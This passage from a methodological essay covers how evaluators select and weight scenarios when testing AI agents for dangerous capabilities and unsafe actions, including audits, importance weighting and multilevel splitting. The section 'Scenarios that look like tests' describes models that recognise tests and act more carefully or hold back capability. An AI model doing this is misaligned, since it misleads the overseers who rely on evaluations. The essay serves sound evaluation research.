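The evaluator should also keep edited copies of a scenario on the same side of the train-test split as the original. Otherwise, the predictor will be tested on scenarios almost identical to ones it was trained on. To learn how well the predictor would do on a new kind of scenario, the evaluator can hold out a whole group, such as every scenario with a particular type of attack, much as Krsteski and Meyer held out whole benchmarks.

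Regret is hard to predict when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a hold-out of 200 scenarios will probably contain no failures, leaving nothing to rank. Graded results, such as milestones reached, still let the evaluator compute a correlation, but the model may get far in a scenario it can't finish.

Large individual prediction errors are also worth investigating. Krsteski and Meyer describe two SWE-bench Verified tasks with the same predicted difficulty. Agents solved one 9% of the time and the other 72%. An OpenAI audit had found that the harder task lacked information needed to solve it, and had discussed the easier one as a case of contamination, meaning models may have seen it in training. In a cyber range, a misconfigured router might make a scenario unexpectedly easy.

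### Auditing the low-rated scenarios

A hold-out covers the whole distribution, but the predictor's most dangerous mistakes are among the scenarios it rates as unpromising, because the search will never select them. The evaluator runs a random sample of those scenarios, called an audit sample, to see what the search would miss.

Suppose the predictor rates 100,000 scenarios as low-risk. The evaluator draws 300 of them at random, runs each once and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in this group is 3/300, or 1%. Running all 100,000 once could still produce 1,000 failures.

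After the audit, the low-rated scenarios could still produce up to 1,000 failing runs, which may be more than the search would find among the high-rated ones. If 1,000 scenarios have a high rating and 20% of them fail, they produce 200 failing runs, a fifth of that limit. Lowering the limit to 10 failing runs would take 30,000 trials without a failure. Even the audit's 300 trials would cost about $50,000 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

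An audit is much better at exposing a bad predictor than at certifying a good one. If 5% of the low-rated scenarios fail, 300 trials will almost certainly include some of those failures, and the evaluator can use them to find what the predictor missed. A single failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate only to about 1.6%, but it gives the evaluator a specific scenario to study. The audit provides no evidence about scenarios outside the group it sampled, including kinds that nobody has built yet.

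### Scenarios that look like tests

Every check so far relies on the model behaving in a test as it would in real use. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual or hold back a capability.

Generated scenarios may be easier to recognise as tests than those written by hand. A generator tends to reuse the same names, phrases and layouts, and its simulated companies may lack the clutter of real ones, such as old emails and half-finished files. Edited copies keep these signs. This is inferred from how generators work, not measured, but an invented example shows how much it could matter.

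Suppose a model takes an unsafe action in 5% of situations it believes are real and in 0.5% of those it recognises as tests. Suppose also that it recognises 20% of handwritten scenarios and 80% of generated ones as tests. The measured failure rate is then 4.1% on the handwritten scenarios and 1.4% on the generated ones. If a careful reference fails 0.5% of the time everywhere, the model's safety regret is 4.5 percentage points in real use, but only 0.9 points when measured on the generated scenarios.

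Recognition can also distort the ranking of scenarios. A predictor trained on these results may learn that scenarios with artificial-looking details are safe, and wrongly steer the search away from them. A hold-out or audit sample from the same generator won't reveal the problem, because the model recognises those scenarios too. Recognition can also make a scenario look more dangerous than it is, if the model treats an obvious simulation as a game and does things it wouldn't do on a real network.

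One check is to rewrite some generated scenarios with details from real systems, keep the task the same, and compare the failure rates of the two versions. In the example, even if the model believed every rewritten scenario was real, the evaluator would need nearly 400 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1.4% and 5%.

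## How can the two be combined, and what would a fair comparison require?

An evaluator who searches for failures can't use the share of failing trials as a failure rate. In the invented case where 2% of scenarios fail 5% of the time, putting half of 200 trials in that risky group yields about 5 failures, or 2.5% of the trials, but the true rate is 0.1%. The same effect appears on a real benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where the hardest-first selection in *Evaluating More with Less* contained nearly twice as many failures as a random one.

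Importance weighting corrects for this if the evaluator knows how likely each scenario was to be chosen. Let D(x) be the probability of scenario x in the distribution of interest, and q(x) the probability that the evaluator selects it. Each result then gets the weight

w(x) = D(x) / q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failing trials, divided by the total number of trials. In the example, risky scenarios make up 2% of the distribution and 50% of the trials, so their weight is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. Five failures count as 0.2 of a failure, and 0.2/200 is 0.1%, the true rate.

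The correction works because q cancels. If f(x) is the failure probability on scenario x, the average weighted result is

Σ q(x) × [D(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = Σ D(x) f(x)

which is the true rate, provided that every scenario that can fail has some chance of selection.

Weighting can also make the estimate more precise. In the example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.22 for 200 random trials. Random sampling would need about 5,300 trials to match that. But this precision depends on the suspicion about the risky group being right. Scenarios outside that group have a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, so one failure there would add almost one percentage point to the estimate.

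### How often to select each scenario

It might seem best to select scenarios in proportion to their failure probability, but Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root of that probability is better when trials are random. The variance of the estimate depends on the average of w²c², where c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Since c² = c, that average is

Σ D(x)² f(x) / q(x)

The selection probabilities must add up to 1. Under that constraint, the sum is smallest when D(x)² f(x) / q(x)² is the same for every scenario, which gives

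q(x) ∝ D(x) √f(x)

Suppose half of all scenarios (group A) fail 25% of the time and the other half (group B) fail 1% of the time.

| Selection rule | Trials in A for each trial in B | Variance per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 0.113 |
| Square root of failure probability | 5 | 0.073 |
| Failure probability | 25 | 0.113 |

Selecting in direct proportion to failure probability is no more precise than random sampling here. It allocates so few trials to group B that each failure there has a weight of 13, so one failure more or fewer changes the estimate a lot. The square-root rule needs about 35% fewer trials than either alternative for the same precision. It is close to Neyman allocation, because √(f(1-f)) is nearly √f when failures are rare.

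If every scenario either always fails or never does, taking the square root changes nothing. Selecting only the failing scenarios would then give an estimate with no error, but to do this, the evaluator would already need to know which scenarios fail.

### The 2018 estimates

Uesato and colleagues applied the square-root rule with their failure predictor. Their method draws random scenarios and keeps each with probability √f, where f is the predicted probability of failure. It runs the agent on the scenarios it keeps and adds 1/√f to a total for each failure. To estimate the failure rate, it divides the total by the number of runs and multiplies by the average of √f over many random scenarios, which it can compute without running the agent.

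An estimate counted as good if it was within a factor of three of the true failure rate. The table shows how many trials each method needed to produce a good estimate 95% of the time.

| | Random sampling | Predictor with weighting | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The true rates came from 5 million random trials in driving and 20 million with the humanoid. The savings in estimating these rates are large, but much smaller than the roughly 200-fold and 3,100-fold savings in finding a first failure. This is because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first one. The cost is still too high for most agent evaluations. At $168 per trial, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 750 trials would cost $126,000 and 15,000 would cost $2.5 million.

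The weighted estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is wrong, as long as no prediction is zero. This means it is correct on average over many evaluations, but most individual estimates can still be too low. Suppose 1% of scenarios always fail and the rest never do, but the predictor gives the failing ones a failure probability of 0.01% and the rest 4%. With 200 trials, the method has only a 10% chance of running any failing scenario, so the estimated failure rate would be zero in nine evaluations out of ten and about 10% in most of the others. Two hundred random trials would find at least one failure 87% of the time.

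Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but their predictor tends to overestimate failure, which makes such blind spots less likely. A predictor of dangerous capabilities that learned from weaker models would tend to underestimate them.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, extend weighting to tests where each result affects the next choice. They start with a fixed set of N test cases and can run only M of them, each at most once. After each result, they can retrain a second model, which predicts where the tested model will do badly, and use it to set the selection probabilities for the remaining cases. They draw the next case at random with those probabilities. If they always took the case with the worst predicted result, the other cases would have no chance of selection, and weighting could not correct for that.

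The weight of the m-th result is

v_m = 1 + [(N - M)/(N - m)] × [1/((N - m + 1) q_m) - 1]

where q_m is the probability that the method had of selecting that case at that step. If all remaining cases were equally likely, the weight is 1. With 1,000 cases and a budget of 100, a first case that was ten times as likely as average to be chosen gets a weight of 0.19. If the evaluator eventually runs the whole set, every weight becomes 1 because there is nothing left to correct for.

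On image-classification benchmarks, this gave more precise estimates than uniform sampling. Results with language models have been less encouraging. When Huang and colleagues tested ProEval, they compared random sampling with four weighted active-testing methods on nine benchmarks, running 1% of each. The weighted methods had a lower average error than random sampling in 13 of the 36 comparisons, a higher one in 21 and the same in two. The results varied too widely over the five runs of each method to show that weighting is worse, but they give little reason to expect a gain from so small a sample.

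The selection rule may be part of the problem. Kossen and colleagues recommend selecting in proportion to expected loss, which for pass-or-fail results is the predicted probability of failure. The example with groups A and B shows that this rule can remove the whole benefit when results are uncertain.

ProEval's own estimate uses no weights, so it doesn't need selection probabilities. It predicts the result of every question from the results so far and from other models' results, then averages the predictions. When it had other models' results on the same questions, its error was lower than that of random sampling on all nine benchmarks. For a benchmark that no model had run before, a version based only on the wording of the questions beat random sampling on six of the nine. The estimate is unreliable for a model unlike the earlier ones.

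### Edited scenarios

Weighting requires knowing how common each scenario is in the distribution of interest and how likely the search was to choose it. When a search edits earlier scenarios, the evaluator usually knows neither. Suppose the search moves a server in a stored cyber range, keeps the new range if it scores well, and repeats this for fifty rounds. Many starting ranges and sequences of edits could have led to the same final range, and each sequence depended on which ranges scored well along the way. To calculate how likely the search was to choose the final range, the evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of all these paths. If a language model writes the edits, the evaluator doesn't know the probability of even one step, or how often the original generator would have produced the final range.

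In simple spaces, the evaluator can instead compute the probability of each edit given the scenarios stored at that moment. This would be possible for the football search, which shifts players by small random amounts. But small shifts almost never reach positions far from the stored ones, so those positions would have very large weights and the estimate would usually miss any failures there.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that any method of searching for bad outputs can produce an estimate if the evaluator can compute the weights. They demonstrate this by adapting an algorithm that breaks models' safeguards by changing a prompt one token at a time. Their version accepts or rejects each change at random, with probabilities chosen so that, in the long run, the search visits each prompt in known proportion. The search can then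 favour prompts that lead to bad outputs, and the evaluator can still estimate how common those outputs are.

A related method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose the model reaches a network's third milestone on 10% of random cyber ranges, reaches the sixth on 10% of those, and completes the attack on 10% of those. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, but the evaluator only has to measure rates of 10%. At each step, the method discards the ranges where the model falls short and replaces them with edited copies of the ones that remain. It rejects an edit if the model falls short on the edited range, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that depends on how common the edited range is compared with the original.

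Splitting needs a graded score, such as milestones reached. Uesato and colleagues didn't try it because their trials recorded only pass or fail. Splitting also needs a distribution precise enough to show whether an edit made a scenario more or less common, and a collection of hand-built ranges doesn't have one.

### Rare outputs in small language models

Low-probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces an output that is too rare for random sampling to be practical. Wu and Hilton studied it in language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than current systems. The prompts were random strings of tokens, such as words that appear in Python code, and the task was to estimate how often the model's top choice for the next token would be a particular rare one. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them with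 about 4 billion random prompts, then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

Two of the tested methods searched for prompts that produce the rare token and used importance weighting. The other two extrapolated from the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts. The better of these two splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,000 runs give about 4 billion artificial samples. Unlike importance weighting, it can estimate the probability of an output that none of the runs produced.

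The weighting methods did better, but that result depended on how Wu and Hilton scored them. An estimate of zero would have an infinite error on their measure, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't know. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment and found that the weighting methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

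Parulekar and Liu also introduced a form of multilevel splitting that edits activations instead of prompts. This method did best on two of the three models, and tied with the recombination method on the third, when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. The recombination method did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator who has to rule out a dangerous capability may reasonably prefer overestimates.

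Both studies deal with a single output token. According to Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) come closer to what an evaluator needs by estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method took far fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model. It addresses randomness between trials on one scenario, not the choice of scenarios.

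None of these experiments involved an agent working through a long task, where the weight would have to account for every step.

### A mixed design

The simplest way to get both a failure rate and a good search from a dangerous-capability evaluation is to divide the budget between the two methods. The table shows one possible division of 1,000 trials.

| Trials | Scenarios | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
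| 500 | Drawn at random from a stated distribution | Estimate the failure rate and audit the predictor |
| 400 | Chosen by regret or by a failure predictor | Find failures |
| 100 | Those on which a failure has occurred | Check each finding with fresh trials |

The evaluator should fix the number of random trials in advance and estimate the failure rate only from them. Stopping as soon as one fails would bias the estimate upwards. If the evaluator runs 500 random trials and all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%, regardless of the results of the adaptive trials.

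The same random trials can also serve as the audit sample. If the predictor rates 95% of scenarios as unpromising, about 475 of the 500 random scenarios will be in that group. After the audit, evaluators can use the results to update the search's predictor, but the results will then no longer provide an independent test of it.

If the adaptive trials have known selection probabilities, the evaluator can combine the adaptive and random results by weighting them. Including random trials prevents extreme weights. If half of the trials are random, every scenario is selected at least half as often as under pure random sampling, so no weight can exceed 2. In the earlier example with the predictor's blind spot, making half of the 200 trials random raises the chance of seeing a failure from 10% to 65%.

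Passing the fresh trials doesn't disprove the original failure, because a few trials can easily miss one that is rare.

Rerunning a broken scenario also can't expose the fault, because it recurs in every run. In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated test environments for agents and checked that a reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed. Their automated reviewer then rejected another 638 candidates that had passed these checks. The most common problem, found in 565 of 1,451 rounds of construction, was a shortcut that earned credit without the intended work. In a dangerous-capability test, success through such a shortcut could be mistaken for the capability itself.

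They also tested whether each explanation of a failure carried over to new tasks that kept the suspected cause but changed details such as the subject or file format. For 48 of the 119 explanations tested, the same error never appeared on the new tasks, and for 20 it appeared on at least two-thirds of them. The rest had mixed results or too few new tasks to judge. An evaluator therefore needs this kind of test, as well as reruns, to claim a general weakness.

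### Why the mixture costs at most twice as much

Uesato and colleagues argue that an evaluator can guard against a bad predictor by running random and predictor-guided estimation in parallel. If the random trials find several failures, the evaluator uses the random estimate, and otherwise uses the guided one. In the worst case, the guided half is useless and the evaluation takes twice as many trials as random sampling alone.

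The same argument applies to finding failures. If random sampling needs 3,000 trials, a half-and-half mixture needs at most 6,000, because half of those are random. It also needs at most twice as many trials as the adaptive method alone. If a share r of the trials is random, the mixture needs at most 1/r times as many trials as random sampling and at most 1/(1-r) times as many as the adaptive method. For a 20% random share, these limits are 5 times and 1.25 times.

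The limit applies to cost only if the evaluator splits money, not trials, between the two methods, since an adaptive method may choose longer tasks or need reference runs. It also assumes that the budget can grow. If the budget is fixed and the adaptive half turns out to be useless, the evaluator has run fewer random trials. They are then less likely to find a failure, and finding none gives a weaker bound on the failure rate. Splitting the budget protects against choosing the wrong method, and this loss is small compared with the possible gain if the adaptive method has a realistic chance of finding many times more failures.

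### Counting the cost of reference runs

A fair comparison gives each method the same total budget, including what it spends on building scenarios, training predictors and running references. Reference runs alone can change the result. Suppose 1% of scenarios fail half the time and the rest never fail. The table compares three ways to use 1,000 trials on random scenarios.

| Plan | Scenarios covered | Chance of seeing no failure |
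|---|---|---|
| One trial of the model on each | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Four trials of the model on each | 250 | 9% |
| Four trials each of the model and a reference | 125 | 31% |

Under the last plan, there is a 28% chance that the 125 scenarios include none that the model can fail. The remaining three percentage points come from cases where they do include some, but the model happens to pass all four trials on each of them.

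A regret-based search could do better than this because it would not choose all its scenarios at random. To match the first plan, it would have to raise the share of scored scenarios that can fail from 1% to about 4%. That is a modest increase compared with the gains in the 2018 experiments. But the search has to learn where to look from the same 125 scenarios, and the first few dozen will probably include no failures.

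When looking for unsafe actions, an evaluator can avoid most of these extra trials by running the reference only on scenarios where the model has failed. In the example, 900 single trials would produce four or five failures on average, with only a 1.1% chance of producing none. Running the model and the reference four more times each on the failed scenarios would add about 36 trials. This doesn't work for hidden capability, because the ordinary trials may not show which scenarios need stronger elicitation.

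Evaluators can also reuse a reference's results for later models if the scenarios stay the same, but they have to repeat elicited trials for each model. A comparison should therefore report the resources needed both with and without existing reference results.

### Repeating the comparison

A single run of each method is weak evidence of which is better, because luck has a large effect on which failures turn up. In the earlier example, random sampling finds a failure 18% of the time with 200 trials, and a better method does so 33% of the time. An experimenter would need about 130 repetitions of each method, with different random seeds, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which comes to about 26,000 trials per method.

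An experimenter can run the trials once, record the results, and replay them to simulate as many searches as needed without running new trials, as in the airline-service experiment. This works for methods that select from a fixed set of scenarios, but not for those that edit or generate scenarios, because new scenarios have no recorded results.

The comparison also needs a version of the adaptive search that uses the model's failure rate instead of regret. The football experiment did not include one. All methods should draw from the same scenario space, with the same limits on size and difficulty.

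### Counting different failures

Raw failure counts favour a method that finds the same failure repeatedly, so a comparison should also count distinct failure modes, meaning groups of failures with the same cause. Huang, Ma and colleagues define the aim of a search as finding as many supported failure modes as possible within a budget that covers building, checking and running the tests. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, and sorted them into 565 groups.

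The number of failure groups depends heavily on the rule for forming them. One method links pairs of failures that seem to have the same cause, then splits any group whose members are not clearly more similar to one another than to failures outside it. On a set of 961 failures, this method produced 505 groups. Without the splitting step, it produced only 23, and one held 650 failures because chains of similar pairs had joined failures that had little in common.

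More testing also produces more groups of failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures fell into 52 groups with one set of agent software and 16 with another, but the first figure came from 143 failures and the second from 37. Huang, Ma and colleagues warn that such counts describe separate searches, not matched comparisons.

To compare random and regret-based selection, an experimenter could pool the failures from both, hide which method found each one, group them by a rule fixed in advance, and count the groups each method found. Repeating the count with a stricter and a looser rule would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the rule. The experimenter should also report how many groups only one method found, since two methods with equal totals may have found different failures.
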